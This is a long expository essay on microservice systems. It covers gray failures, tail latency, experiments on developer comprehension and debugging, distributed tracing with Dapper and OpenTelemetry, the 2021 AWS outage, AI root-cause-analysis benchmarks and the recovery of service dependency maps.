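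In 2017, Peng Huang and six colleagues used the term "gray failure" for cases in which a component is neither working properly nor completely dead. *Paper review. Gray Failure* (muratbuffalo, 2019) lists examples including random loss of network messages, memory leaks and unreliable disks. Huang argues that the defining feature is "differential observability", meaning that different observers reach different conclusions about whether the component is healthy. In an example from The Paper Trail's *Gray Failures* (2020), a company tests its service from inside the data centre and gets good results, while an overloaded firewall has been keeping users out for an hour.

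The natural remedy is to judge a service's health by evidence from its callers as well as its own reports. Huang's later system, Panorama, does this by automatically turning components into observers of one another. A service's health then depends partly on how it interacts with other components, which an inspector can't see by looking at the service alone.

Delays are a problem even when every monitor is accurate and every part meets its target. When an order needed five independent services that were each slow 1% of the time, it had about a 4.9% chance of being slow. For a request that needs 100 such parts, the chance is

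1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

If a request has to wait for 100 parts, and each part is fast 99% of the time, about 63% of requests are slow. With 10 parts, just under 10% would be slow.

A request may be slow even when none of the parts it uses has a bug. ClickHouse, a database company, attributes such delays to background work and brief competition for resources inside otherwise healthy systems. Engineers can follow slow requests from service to service with distributed tracing, and they can set stricter targets for each part. To keep slow requests to 1% overall when each request uses 100 parts, each part could be slow only about once in 10,000 calls. A team would need to know how many other parts each request uses before it could set this target for its own part.

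## Do programmers understand services better than a single program?

Parnas thought programmers would find a well-divided program easier to read, but he relied only on his own judgment. Researchers have since run several experiments on how well people understand services. Only one compared services with a monolith, and the people who worked on the monolith did better.

Simhandl, Paulweber and Zdun (2023), in *Developer's Cognitive Effort Maintaining Monoliths vs. Microservices*, randomly assigned 42 participants to either the monolithic or the microservice version of a trading system. They tracked participants' eye movements while they looked for the code behind a feature and made a change. Participants with the monolith were significantly more successful. The two groups also differed significantly in how long they took to find the feature and how much visual effort they spent on it.

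The eye movements suggest a possible reason. Programmers can read unfamiliar code from the top down, guessing that something must calculate the price, for example, and looking for code that confirms it. They can also read from the bottom up, piecing together individual lines to work out what the program does. Participants with the service version read from the bottom up more often. Perhaps readers can follow a guess through a monolith, but with services they lose track at each network call and have to start again from the details on the other side. This is speculative, because eye tracking records where people look, not why.

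Finding a feature also tests system-level understanding, because the reader doesn't yet know which service contains it. The benefit Parnas described begins once the reader has found the right module. If Simhandl and colleagues had told participants which service to open and asked only for a change inside it, participants might have done as well with the services as with the monolith, or better.

The bigger problem is that this trading system was small enough for newcomers to work on in an experiment, whereas companies usually adopt services when a program has grown too large for one team. A newcomer can skim much of a small monolith. In a program with millions of lines, a search for "price" might return thousands of matches, so being able to ignore most of the code would help more. But a program that size would be split into hundreds of services, with many more network calls to trace. It's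 hard to predict which effect would be larger, and a fair test would require building the same very large system both as a monolith and as services.

### Comparing services with other services

In the other experiments, all participants work with services, and the researchers vary the design or the documentation. These experiments can show what helps people understand a program that has already been split, but not whether splitting it helps.

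Bogner and colleagues (2019), in *On the impact of service-oriented patterns on software evolvability*, built two versions of a small web shop, one with seven services and one with nine. The nine-service version used design patterns (standard solutions to common design problems) to make later changes easier. The researchers gave 69 bachelor's students 90 minutes to make three changes to one version or the other.

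The last change was to make the shop send an email and add an entry to a marketing database whenever a product was added. In the pattern version, the product service publishes a message about each new product that other services can receive, so it doesn't have to call them. Students who completed this change took 13 minutes on average with the patterns and 26 without, but only 17 students got that far. The pattern group was 15% slower on the first change and 22% faster on the second, and neither difference was statistically significant. The median student in each group completed one of the three changes.

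Even the clear result has a weakness, because the researchers designed the pattern version with these changes in mind, much as Parnas chose the five changes for his index program. The pattern version also had 29% more code. The researchers suspect that the extra services slowed students down until they got used to them.

Reading an interface is a much narrower task. Bogner, Wójcik and Zimmermann (2024), in *How Do Microservice API Patterns Impact Understandability?*, showed 65 people short examples of service interfaces and asked 12 questions about them. More than half of the participants were professionals. Each person saw half of the examples with a design pattern and half without. A wrong answer scored 0, and a correct one scored

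1 − t/T,

where t is the time the person took and T is the longest anyone took on that question.

Five of the six patterns raised scores significantly, but mostly by a small amount. The most effective one arranges related data in a hierarchy. On one of the two questions about it, 67% of people answered correctly with the pattern and 17% without it. On the other, everyone answered correctly either way. In another example, adding the message "Login Failed" to the reply to a failed login didn't help; 57% of people interpreted the reply correctly with the message and 60% without it.

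Local reasoning relies on people reading interfaces correctly. If most people can misread an interface a few lines long, a reader who skips the code behind it may draw the wrong conclusion even when the interface is accurate and complete.

Diagrams can help with questions that concern many services at once. Genfer, Serbout and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Security Tactics in Microservice APIs using Annotated Software Architecture Decomposition Models*, asked 60 students and ten industry experts to identify and assess the security features of two microservice systems. Participants gave significantly more correct answers when they had summary metrics and automatically generated diagrams with the security features marked. Novices benefited most from the diagrams, while senior developers could rely on experience. People who spent longer on the tasks didn't score significantly better,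 which suggests that extra time with the documentation doesn't make up for the lack of a good diagram. The experiment didn't include a monolith, however, and diagrams might help readers of a monolith just as much.

The form of the diagram seems to matter less. In *Comparing 2D and Augmented Reality Visualizations for Microservice System Understandability* (2023), 20 participants used either flat maps of services or three-dimensional ones in augmented reality. The three-dimensional maps helped novices find dependencies between services but made no difference to the other tasks. In *Visualizing and Exploring Data Access in Microservices Using Interactive Treemaps* (2025), six professional developers explored a system through diagrams of nested rectangles. The study was qualitative, so it did not measure how much the diagrams helped.

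### How long debugging takes

Evidence about larger systems comes from engineers who maintain them. For *Fault Analysis and Debugging of Microservice Systems*, Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2018) interviewed 16 engineers at 12 companies about systems with about 50 to more than 1,000 services. The engineers described 22 faults and estimated the hours they had spent on each, checking their estimates with colleagues and against bug records.

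Seven of the faults each lay inside a single service, such as an error in formatting prices in French, and took about 8 hours on average. Ten arose from interactions between services and took 37 hours on average. One of these, which took 56 hours, made a meeting system display messages in the wrong order because nothing controlled the sequence in which its services delivered them. The other five faults lay in the settings of the software that runs the services and took 40 hours on average.

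Zhou and colleagues discussed each fault with the engineer who reported it and concluded that interaction faults are particular to microservices. That seems too strong, because a function in a monolith can also return something its caller doesn't expect. This is similar to one of their cases, in which a price query went wrong because it didn't allow for an unexpected output from a service it depended on. Some of the gap between 8 and 37 hours probably exists because bugs that involve several parts are hard to find in any program. The survey has no debugging times for monoliths, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the network.

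The engineers' tools may matter. Some searched through plain text logs, and others used software that gathers the logs in one place and draws charts from them. A third group could also view traces, which record a single request's path through the services. Engineers who used traces spent less than half as long on interaction faults as those who used plain logs. But the figure for traces is an average of two faults, and the engineers chose their own tools, so the faults may have differed in difficulty.

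Zhou and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled comparison. They built TrainTicket, a ticket-booking system with 41 services, and reproduced all 22 faults in it. Six graduate students who knew the system debugged the faults. For each fault, the researchers randomly chose a different student for each set of tools.

| Average hours to find and fix an interaction fault | Plain logs | Searchable logs and charts | Traces as well |
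|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' own systems (5, 3 and 2 faults) | 45 | 35 | 20 |
| TrainTicket (the same 10 faults each time) | 5.8 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

In TrainTicket, the student with traces was the fastest on all ten interaction faults. One of these faults gave important customers too small a refund when they cancelled a ticket, because one service hadn't passed on their login details. The student with plain logs noticed a low refund rate in the food service and suspected the calculation there. The student with charts suspected it too. The student with traces saw that the cancellation also called a configuration service, whose logs contained an even lower rate, and this led them closer to the fault. All three fixed it, in 5.4 hours with plain logs, 3.6 with charts and 3.2 with traces.

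The researchers then added a tool that compares the traces of a failed and a successful request and highlights the differences. On nine of the interaction faults, the tool cut the average time from 3.2 hours to 2.1. Tracing helped much less with faults inside a single service, and students fixed four of those so easily with plain logs that they needed nothing else.

Every student failed on the same two faults, whichever set of tools they used. One was a mismatch between two memory limits, which sometimes caused the software that runs the services to kill a service. A trace may not show such a fault, because the calls can be in the right order and still fail.

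Good tools can therefore save much of the time engineers lose to interactions, at least in a system of this size. The traces that students compared contained about 200 to 2,700 events. Zhou and colleagues warn that a trace in a large industrial system can contain millions, which may make such visual comparison impractical.

Changing the system may also help. In *A Case for Microservices Orchestration Using Workflow Engines* (2022), one person debugged some of the same faults in a version that used Temporal, a workflow engine. A workflow engine runs the steps of a process from a single definition and records each one, so a reader can see the order of processing in one place. The reported debugging times were shorter than in the original study, and one of the two faults that every student had failed to debug took 0.4 hours. This evidence is only suggestive, because there was one user and no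 control group, but it is consistent with the drawback of Parnas's design, which hid the order of processing from readers.

### AI coding agents

AI coding agents, which read, edit and test code on their own, face the same difficulty when a change affects several codebases. For *CrossSWE*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) collected 171 real changes that each involve at least two repositories, the separate stores where teams keep their code. In one change, a login program had to pass browser cookies along as a list, and a gateway had to send each cookie separately. The researchers tested every combination of old and new code and kept only the changes that did not work until every repository had been updated.

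The best of the five models tested, GPT-6.1 Sol, completed 58% of the tasks. Inconsistencies between repositories were the most common kind of failure, at 44%. When the model had to change only one of two repositories but could still read both, its success rate rose to 65%.

That difference is weak evidence that boundaries between repositories make changes harder, because two changes are harder to get right than one wherever the code is. If success on the two changes were independent, a model that got 65% of single changes right would get both right only about 42% of the time (0.65² ≈ 0.42). Success is probably correlated, since a model that understands one half of a task is more likely to understand the other. Even so, 58% is little evidence of a large extra penalty for crossing a boundary.

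Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WideSWE*, tested seven combinations of model and agent software on 120 tasks of this kind. The best combination completed 42.5% of the tasks but got at least one repository right in 83%. In some failures, the agent never noticed that another repository needed to change. In others, it changed every repository but made a mistake. One task required a program to send structured information about errors to another program. The agent made both programs use plain text instead, and its tests passed because it had written the same mistake into them. Dubray's emulator had hidden a mistake in his payment software in the same way.

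Wang and colleagues also compared two ways of working on 89 of the tasks. An agent that could see all the repositories at once completed 36 tasks, while one that worked in each repository separately completed 32. Although the totals were close, 12 tasks succeeded only when the agent could see all the repositories, and 8 only when it worked in them separately. Working separately mostly helped the agent make changes it would otherwise have left out. Seeing all the repositories let it use related code as a guide to how the new code should behave.

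But repositories aren't the same as services. Many of these tasks involve libraries that programmers build into other programs, and a company can keep all its services in one repository. Other benchmarks do use running services. For example, *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (2026) tests how well agents speed up existing microservice systems, where interactions between services can cause delays. *Can AI Agents Generate Microservices?* (2026) tests how well they write new services. Neither gives agents the same job in a monolith for comparison.

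Fagbola's banking platform would suit such a test because it exists in two editions that behaved alike in testing. A researcher could ask the same agent to make the same change in both editions many times. Agents can also work on much more code than a volunteer could read in an afternoon, so researchers could repeat the comparison on systems as large as the ones companies adopt services for. The results might not apply to people, who read more slowly and remember a system from one week to the next.

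## How do engineers follow one request across many services?

Engineers follow a request across services with distributed tracing, which reconstructs the chain of calls from records that each service makes separately. A monolith's error report usually lists the calls that led to a failure, but once calls cross a network, no single machine has the whole list. When students debugged TrainTicket, those who had traces fixed the faults between services fastest.

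### Tracing one order

When a customer presses "buy" in the online shop, the checkout generates a random number called a trace ID, which labels every record of this order. It also opens a span, a record of one step, with a start time, a name such as "place order" and its own ID. When the checkout calls the payment service, it puts both IDs in the message. The payment service opens its own span, copies the trace ID into it and lists the checkout's span as its parent. If the payment service then calls a fraud checker, it sends the same trace ID and the payment span's ID. Each service adds an end time when it finishes and sends its span to a central store.

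Software at the store gathers all the spans with the same trace ID and attaches each one to its parent. This produces a tree, whose root is the one span without a parent. The trace of a slow order might look like this, with times in milliseconds since the customer pressed "buy":

```
place order (checkout)          0 to 940    took 940
|-- get items (cart)           10 to 40     took  30
|-- look up prices (prices)    40 to 110    took  70
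|-- reserve goods (stock)      40 to 160    took 120
|-- charge card (payment)     170 to 820    took 650
|   |-- check for fraud       180 to 560    took 380
|   `-- contact bank          565 to 810    took 245
`-- send email (email)        830 to 930    took 100
```

To find out why the order took so long, an engineer can work backwards from the end, checking at each point what the checkout was waiting for. It waited for the email last, and before that for the payment, the stock and the cart. Engineers call this chain the critical path. Its four calls took 100 + 650 + 120 + 30 = 900 milliseconds, and the checkout's own work took the other 40.

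The checkout asked for prices and stock at the same time, and the stock service took longer, so the price lookup is not on the critical path. Even an instant price lookup wouldn't speed up the order, and an instant stock service would save only 50 milliseconds because the checkout would still have to wait for the prices. The fraud check takes 40% of the total time, but the checkout's developers may not know it exists, since only the payment service calls it.

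These times come from different machines, whose clocks may differ. If the payment service's clock were 300 milliseconds behind, the service would seem to have started charging the card before the customer pressed "buy". Sigelman and colleagues explain that Google's tracing system, Dapper, uses the caller's clock to limit when the service could have handled the request. The payment service must have received the request after the checkout sent it and replied before the checkout got the answer.

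### How Google traced almost everything

A single Google search could involve thousands of machines and many services, including separate ones for spelling, advertisements, images and news. An engineer could see that searches were slow but not which service was responsible. Teams added and changed services from week to week, so the engineer might not know which ones a search used, and other teams had written most of them. A service might also be slow only because an unrelated program was using it heavily.

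Researchers had already tried several ways to connect records from different machines. Some systems inferred the connections statistically from the messages, which required no changes to the programs but was imprecise. Others, including X-Trace (2007) and an early version of Magpie (2003), attached an ID to each request. Magpie later replaced the IDs with a description, written for each application, of how its events were related. X-Trace also recorded steps between layers of software inside one machine. Sigelman and colleagues kept the IDs but recorded less than X-Trace to keep the overhead of tracing very low.

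Low overhead mattered because a team that noticed its service slowing down might switch tracing off, and a trace with missing services is much less useful. For the same reason, the designers didn't want to rely on application programmers, who might forget to add the tracing code or get it wrong. They also needed the system to handle Google's growth for several years, and they wanted traces available within about a minute.

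Google's engineers put Dapper's tracing code into a few libraries that almost every Google program already used. One library handled remote calls, so it could add the request's IDs to each message and time the reply. Others handled threads and postponed tasks, so a request kept its IDs when a program set it aside and resumed it later. The core code was under 1,000 lines in C++ and under 800 in Java. Of several thousand applications, 73 needed some manual work to pass the IDs along correctly, and a very small number communicated in ways that Dapper didn't cover.

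To limit the cost further, Dapper recorded only a sample of requests. Sigelman and colleagues measured how different sampling rates affected a group of web search machines:

| Share of requests traced | Change in average delay | Change in requests handled |
|---|---|---|
| All | +16.3% | −1.48% |
| 1 in 2 | +9.4% | −0.73% |
| 1 in 4 | +6.4% | −0.30% |
| 1 in 8 | +4.1% | −0.23% |
| 1 in 16 | +2.1% | −0.08% |
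| 1 in 1,024 | −0.2% | −0.06% |

The delay measurements had an error of about 2.5%, so the last two rows show no detectable slowdown. Dapper's first version traced one request in 1,024. Google still collected more than a terabyte of traces a day and had to discard some before storing them.

They kept or discarded each trace as a whole, using a calculation on the trace ID that gives the same result for every span in the trace. If they had instead given each span an independent 50% chance of being kept, only one in 256 of the shop's eight-span orders would have kept all its spans.

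Dapper was most useful for finding out why services were slow. The team that rebuilt a service for reviewing advertisements used it from the first prototypes onwards, and estimated that it helped them cut delays by a factor of about a hundred. For example, they found that their service sent some queries to the master copy of a database when a read-only copy, which took fewer resources to query, would have done.

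Google web search had dozens of subsystems, and Sigelman and colleagues report that even the company's best engineers "routinely guess wrong" about what causes delays in such systems. Traces from Dapper, Google's tracing system, revealed many resource-intensive queries caused by unintended interactions between services. Engineers could often fix these easily, but had struggled to find them before Dapper. This evidence comes from Dapper's designers, who had no comparison group. But about 200 Google engineers used its web interface on a typical weekday, which suggests they found it worthwhile.

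Traces can also help with audits. Google used them to check whether applications encrypted their messages properly, and whether programs with sensitive data communicated only with authorized ones. Sigelman and colleagues thought this gave "greater assurance than source code audits", since a trace records what a program did when it ran. A trace can prove that a forbidden call happened, but finding none in a sample of traces is weak evidence that none ever happen. If the email service made 100 forbidden calls a day and the shop traced one request in 1,024, the shop would have only about a 9% chance of seeing any of them on a given day.

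### From one company's libraries to a common standard

Dapper depended on nearly all of Google's programs using the same framework for remote calls, which had versions in two languages. Most companies can't count on that uniformity. In OpenTelemetry's demonstration shop, for example, several services are each written in a different language. The trace of an order would break if the checkout service wrote the trace ID in a form that the payment service couldn't read.

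OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that began in 2019 as a merger of two earlier tracing projects. It provides a common format for telemetry and libraries for the main programming languages. Services usually pass the trace ID and the caller's span ID in a standard message header, along with a flag that shows whether the caller is recording the request. OpenTelemetry also has ready-made code that creates spans for many popular web frameworks and databases, so programmers get much of what Google's shared libraries provided.

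A company can store the resulting traces itself or pay one of many vendors that store and search telemetry. A common format makes it easier to change vendors, since the services can keep producing the same spans. Developers also use the format to record what AI agents do. It doesn't reduce the amount of data, and vendors often charge by volume, so most large users have the same reason as Google to throw away most of their traces.

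### Catching a rare failure

Random sampling works badly for rare problems. If the shop handles 1,000 requests a second, it handles 86.4 million a day. A bug that makes one request in 100,000 fail therefore strikes 864 times a day. If the shop keeps one trace in 1,000, it will record an average of 0.864 of these failures a day. The chance of recording none at all on a given day is

0.999⁸⁶⁴ ≈ 0.42.

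Random sampling is better for understanding what usually happens than for explaining a specific failure. Sigelman and colleagues found that low sampling rates did not hinder most important analyses of busy services, because any notable pattern would occur thousands of times. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants to know why searches are slow in general. Even an example of the shop's bug might turn up within a few days. But if a customer complains about a particular order, the chance that the shop kept its trace is only one in 1,000.

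Services with little traffic can trace every request. Google was moving to a system with a target number of traces per second, so that low-traffic services would sample a larger share of their requests. This doesn't help the shop, because it is busy and its bug is rare.

A better remedy is tail-based sampling, in which the system decides whether to keep a trace after the request has finished. Dapper used head-based sampling, in which the system decides at the start, before the outcome is known. With tail-based sampling, every service records every request and sends its spans to a collector. The collector holds the spans for, say, 30 seconds, then keeps the traces that contain an error or a long delay, plus a small random sample of the rest for comparison. The shop's engineers would then have traces of all 864 failures.

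The memory and storage needed depend on the size of the system. Spans in Dapper's store averaged 426 bytes. At that size, the shop's eight-span orders would produce 3.4 megabytes of spans a second, or about 294 gigabytes a day. Holding 30 seconds' worth would take only about 100 megabytes of memory, and the 864 failed orders would add only 3 megabytes a day to the store.

A system with 100,000 requests a second and 1,000 spans per request would produce 43 gigabytes of span data a second. Holding 30 seconds of that data would take 1.3 terabytes of memory, so the system would have to spread the work over many collectors and send all the spans from one request to the same collector. The services would also have to record every request, which added 16% to the delay in Google's test. That test used an especially demanding service on hardware from around 2010, so the slowdown could be much smaller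 elsewhere.

Late spans are another difficulty. Half of Dapper's trace data reached the central store within 15 seconds, but about a quarter of the time, the slowest 2% could take hours. A collector that waits 30 seconds would have to evaluate some requests before all their spans had arrived.

Tail-based sampling also catches only the failures that its rules cover. If a bug charges customers twice without causing an error or a delay, the trace looks normal, so the collector will probably discard it.

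### What a trace leaves out

Even a complete trace has gaps where services don't take part in tracing. In the slow order, the payment service recorded that the bank took 245 milliseconds, but the bank won't share its spans, so the shop can't see what took so long. An old service that nobody has updated to support tracing leaves the same kind of gap. If it doesn't pass on the trace ID it receives, the calls it makes may show up as separate traces with no visible connection to the order.

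Queued work causes a similar break. Many shops would have the checkout queue an email request and finish the order without waiting for the email to be sent. Unless the queued request carries the trace ID, the trace ends there, and an engineer reading it can't tell whether the customer got the email.

Programs also save time by handling several requests together, for example by writing ten orders to disk in one operation. Each Dapper trace covered a single request, so Dapper attributed the whole write to one order and none of it to the other nine. An engineer reading that trace could conclude that the order required an unusual amount of work.

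Services can also delay each other's requests without calling each other. When the checkout and the warehouse app overloaded the stock service in the earlier example, requests waited 12 seconds. A trace of an order would show that the stock service took 12 seconds, and the engineer might look for a bug in it. The warehouse app wouldn't appear in the trace, because it had nothing to do with that order.

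Sigelman and colleagues acknowledged that Dapper could often show which part of a system was slow without showing why. They suggested that services record their queue lengths in their spans, and that engineers compare requests that overlap in time. Either would help here, but measurements of total traffic, broken down by caller, would help more.

Most traces also leave out the contents of messages. To protect privacy, Dapper recorded the name of each call but not the data sent with it, although programmers could add notes. Without such a note, if a checkout charged £400 for a £40 kettle, the trace would show that the card was charged but not the amount, and every span would still have the right length and parent.

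Even so, traces can make some properties of the whole system much easier to check. If Google's sample shop kept the money for an order it failed to ship, the trace would contain a successful payment, a failed shipment and no refund. An auditor could write a short program to search for every trace with that pattern, without reading any of the services' code. But the auditor would have to think of the pattern first, and the search would cover only the traces kept by sampling.

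### When the monitoring fails too

A failure can interrupt the telemetry that services send to engineers. On December 7, 2021, an outage at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, caused problems for services including Netflix, Tinder and Amazon's own shop (Fortune, 2021).

AWS ran its monitoring and several other basic services on an internal network, separate from the main network that customers' programs used. According to AWS (2021), an automatic attempt to add capacity to one service at 7:30 that morning caused a surge of connections between the two networks. The surge overloaded the devices linking them, and AWS's engineers immediately lost access to the live monitoring data they needed to find the source of the congestion.

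The engineers turned to logs and found errors in the internal system for looking up network addresses. By 9:28 a.m. they had moved that system's traffic away from the congested routes. The address errors stopped, but the congestion continued, and the engineers still had no live monitoring. The network devices did not fully recover until 2:22 p.m., nearly seven hours after the trouble began.

AWS listed the loss of monitoring first among the reasons for the slow repair. The tools for releasing new software also ran on the internal network and were affected. The engineers also made changes very cautiously to avoid breaking the many customer programs that were still working.

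AWS's customers also lost information. CloudWatch, which they use to monitor their own programs, ran late throughout the outage and failed to record a small amount of data. The congestion also interfered with the public status page, which AWS was able to update by 8:22, and made it harder for customers to open support cases until 2:25.

A monolith can lose its monitoring in the same way. But if it runs on one machine and writes its log to that machine's disk, then after a crash an engineer can often still read everything the program recorded. When the monitoring of a service system fails, the logs of individual services may survive, but engineers lose the tools that combine them. They then have to diagnose the outage from evidence about individual services. AWS's engineers spent about two hours on a real problem they found in the logs, but solving it didn't end the outage.

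A company can reduce this risk by running its monitoring on separate machines and networks. AWS planned a new support system that would run in several regions at once. Complete separation is impossible, though, because monitoring has to connect to the system it monitors.

### Does telemetry reveal the cause?

If telemetry is enough to explain failures, a capable investigator should be able to find their causes using all of it and nothing else. Researchers now test this with AI models. *OpenRCA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) contains 335 failures from a telecoms system, a bank and an online market, along with 68 gigabytes of logs, measurements and traces. For each failure, a model is given the half-hour in which it occurred and must identify when it started, which component started it, why it happened, or some combination of these. The model chooses components and reasons from lists, and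 gets credit only if every part of its answer is right.

When the benchmark came out, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. It solved none of the cases that required the time, component and reason together.

A correct answer did not always mean that the model understood the failure. In one case from the bank, the question asked only for the component, and the model got full credit for correctly naming a server called Tomcat01. But it concluded that the server was losing network messages, when according to the benchmark's label they were arriving late.

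Newer models do much better. *From General Agents to RCA Experts* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on the most recent fifth of the cases. The agent solved 55% of the cases for the telecoms system, 57% for the bank and 23% for the market. Adding a system that learns from earlier cases and their answers raised the scores to 73%, 64% and 37%. These tests are small, and the telecoms scores represent six and eight cases out of 11.

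More recent results come from Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026), a benchmark of 59 tasks about failures in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that manages services across many machines. In one task, customers can't reach a shop's website because a network rule blocks all traffic to it. The agent has to list every root cause and scores zero if it misses one. Otherwise, its score is the share of its list that is correct, so naming the right cause and one wrong one earns 50%.

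The best model scored 47% at the benchmark's launch in May 2026. By late November, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark* page listed GPT-5.6 Sol first with 56.2% and Step 5 Preview second with 55.6%. Longer investigations did not reliably help. At the launch, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 83 steps per task and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 averaged 31 and scored 46%. Artificial Analysis and IBM found that models that investigated too much tended to list symptoms as causes.

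A high overall score also doesn't mean that a method will suit a particular company. In *Pooled Leaderboards Hide System-Specific Winners*, Hu, Liu and Fu (2026) examined OpenRCA and two similar benchmarks, which together cover 11 systems. As the title indicates, the method with the best combined score may not be the best for a given system.

The low scores in OpenRCA mostly reflect models missing answers that the telemetry contains, because Xu and colleagues kept only failures that people could diagnose. Three experienced engineers checked 412 failures and kept 335. They removed the other 77 (19%) when they couldn't find the cause in the telemetry, when the telemetry was missing, or when it pointed to a different cause from the recorded one. Since the 77 include mislabelled cases and missing files, we can't tell how often complete telemetry was insufficient. The benchmark therefore can't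 show how often real telemetry contains the answer.

Part of the difficulty is the amount of data. Gopal and Krishnan (2026), in *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?*, extracted about 2 gigabytes for one half-hour, far more than a model can read at once. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *EviRCA*, used ordinary software to reduce this data to short summaries of what looked abnormal, then gave the model only those summaries and a few simple tools to investigate them. Two models solved 41% and 44% of the OpenRCA cases this way, while earlier methods using the same models solved at most 15%.

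Wang and colleagues then studied the remaining failures and found that the model mainly struggled to judge evidence the software had already given it. When a machine develops a fault, for example, the services running on it may all slow down while the machine's own measurements look normal. The telemetry then shows the effects of the fault but not its source. An investigator has to know that those services share a machine, and recognize that their slowing down together, while services elsewhere didn't, suggests the machine is at fault.

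Knowledge of the particular system helps a lot with such judgements. Gopal and Krishnan used two separately running copies of the online market with the same design. They studied a model's mistakes on one copy and extracted rules about which telemetry patterns indicate which faults. With these rules, the model solved 36% of the cases on the other copy, up from 14%. With rules it wrote from just the names of the faults and measurements, it solved only 19%, so most of the benefit came from experience with real failures. They also report that RCAFlow, another recent system, solved 47% of the telecoms cases with a file of knowledge about handling faults and 16% without it.

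Engineers also learn more from traces and measurements when they already understand the system. Someone who has worked on the shop for years knows that the stock service always slows down when the warehouse takes deliveries, but a newcomer with the same charts doesn't.

The benchmarks also accept fairly shallow causes as answers. In OpenRCA, "high disk I/O read usage" can be a correct answer, although an engineer would still not know why the component was reading too much from its disk. In the AWS outage, live monitoring might have led engineers to the overloaded devices within minutes, but it would not have explained why programs on the internal network kept trying to connect. Those programs had well-tested code meant to make them back off when the network was congested, but AWS traced the problem to a hidden flaw that stopped the code from working properly. The code had been running for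 many years before the flaw showed up.

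## Can anyone draw an accurate map of a large service system?

Engineers tracing a failure and auditors tracking card numbers both need to know which services call which. A dependency graph maps these calls, with a point for each service and an arrow to every service it calls. A developer could draw one from memory for a shop with six services. For companies with thousands of services, the maps that researchers and engineers have reconstructed all have gaps or errors.

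### Why nobody can look the map up

*Lifting the veil on Meta's microservice architecture* (Huye, Shkuro and Sambasivan, 2023) examines the services behind apps such as Facebook and Instagram. On 21 December 2022, Meta had 18,500 services, with more than 12 million running copies. Each team controls its own services, and nobody coordinates the overall design. Over 22 months, teams launched 180,000 new services, about 270 a day, and retired about 90% of them.

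Most of this turnover came from a platform that runs machine-learning models and registers each customer's model as a separate service. On an average day, these models made up 60% of all services. The other services were more stable, but only 40% of them existed for the whole 22 months. A diagram drawn at the start would have been badly out of date by the end.

It's also unclear what should count as a single service on the map. The machine-learning platform does one job but appears as thousands of services. A system that schedules the training of models appears as one service with over 270,000 instances. Without these two, Meta had 7,400 services instead of 18,500. Huye and colleagues found no systematic way to identify such cases.

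Counts for Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, vary even more. *A Microservice Graph Generator with Production Characteristics* (2024) describes the data Alibaba released from 2022 as covering more than 17,000 microservices. Winchester, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Complexity at Scale*, counted about 65,000 in Alibaba's 2022 data. The two teams may have selected or counted the services differently.

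The arrows on the map are hard to draw accurately because calls between services depend on what users do. *Characterizing Microservice Dependency and Performance* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studied Alibaba's call graphs, which show the calls that a single request sets off. For example, when the system ranks products for a shopper, the calls it makes depend on whether the shopper has a coupon. More than 10% of the call graphs included over 40 different microservices. But about 5% of the microservices appeared in 90% of the graphs, so the busiest part of the system is fairly easy to map.

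Some parts of a large service system are harder to map than others. Winchester and colleagues examined 97 billion calls over two weeks and found about 544,000 links from one microservice to another. Requests used nearly 80 million different combinations of these links, even when the researchers ignored the order of calls and any repeats. The busiest 1% of microservices received 87% of the calls, while 21% received fewer than ten calls each over the two weeks.

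A map of two weeks of calls can also misrepresent any particular minute. The microservice with the 26th most callers over the whole period ranked 4,809th by average number of callers per minute, because many services called it at some point but few did so at the same time.

### Three ways to recover a map

One method is static analysis, in which a tool reads the source code and settings without running the system. The tool lists the services, often from deployment files, which specify what to start and how. It then searches the code for anything that looks like a network call, works out where each call goes, and draws an arrow for it.

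Another method combines the traces that services record as they handle requests. Whenever a span's parent belongs to a different service, the software draws an arrow from the parent's service to the span's. The arrows from many traces, with duplicates removed, form the map.

Engineers can also infer the map from network traffic, without changing the services. Software on each machine records which addresses connect to each other, then looks up which service was using each address at the time. *CrossTrace* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, in which programs attached to the operating system record spans and a central service joins related spans into traces. This is harder than finding which services connect, because it requires working out which incoming request led to each outgoing call.

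Suppose part of the online shop consists of five services: checkout, stock, payment, fraud and email. The checkout calls the stock and payment services on every order, and sends email requests through a queue. The payment service calls the fraud service, but only for orders over £1,000. The checkout also contains old code that calls the fraud service directly, but somebody has switched that code off in the settings. The correct map of current calls therefore has four arrows, and each method could get it wrong:

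| Arrow | Static analysis | Traces | Network traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkout to stock | Finds it | Find it | Finds it |
| Checkout to payment | Misses it if the tool can't work out the address from the settings | Find it | Finds it |
| Payment to fraud | Finds it | Miss it if the sample has no order over £1,000 | Misses it if no such order arrives during the recording |
| Checkout to email | Misses it if the tool can't match the sender and receiver of the queue | Miss it if the queued request has no trace ID | Shows the checkout and the email service each connecting to the queue |
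| Checkout to fraud (switched off) | Draws it because the code exists | Draw it if the payment span is lost | Draws it if the list of addresses is out of date |

The false arrow in the last row has a different cause in each case. With traces, if the payment service's span goes missing, the fraud service's span has no visible parent. Software that attaches such spans to the top of the trace would wrongly show the checkout calling the fraud service. With network traffic, a copy of the fraud service might shut down and a new copy of the stock service might get its old address. Software with an outdated list of addresses would then record the checkout's calls to stock as calls to fraud.

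### How accurate the recovered maps are

Schneider, Bakhtin and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Static Analysis Architecture Recovery Tools for Microservice Applications*, ran nine static tools on 17 open-source Java applications. Each application had between 5 and 17 components, including databases. The researchers compared the results with maps that people had drawn and checked by hand, which contained 385 connections in total. Only three tools found a useful number of connections, and two of those couldn't analyse every application:

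| Tool | Connections to find | Found | Missed | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code2DFD | 385 | 320 | 65 | 27 |
| Attack Graph Generator | 324 | 279 | 45 | 432 |
| MicroDepGraph | 245 | 124 | 121 | 2 |

Five other tools were also meant to find connections. Three found none at all, and the other two found four and seven.

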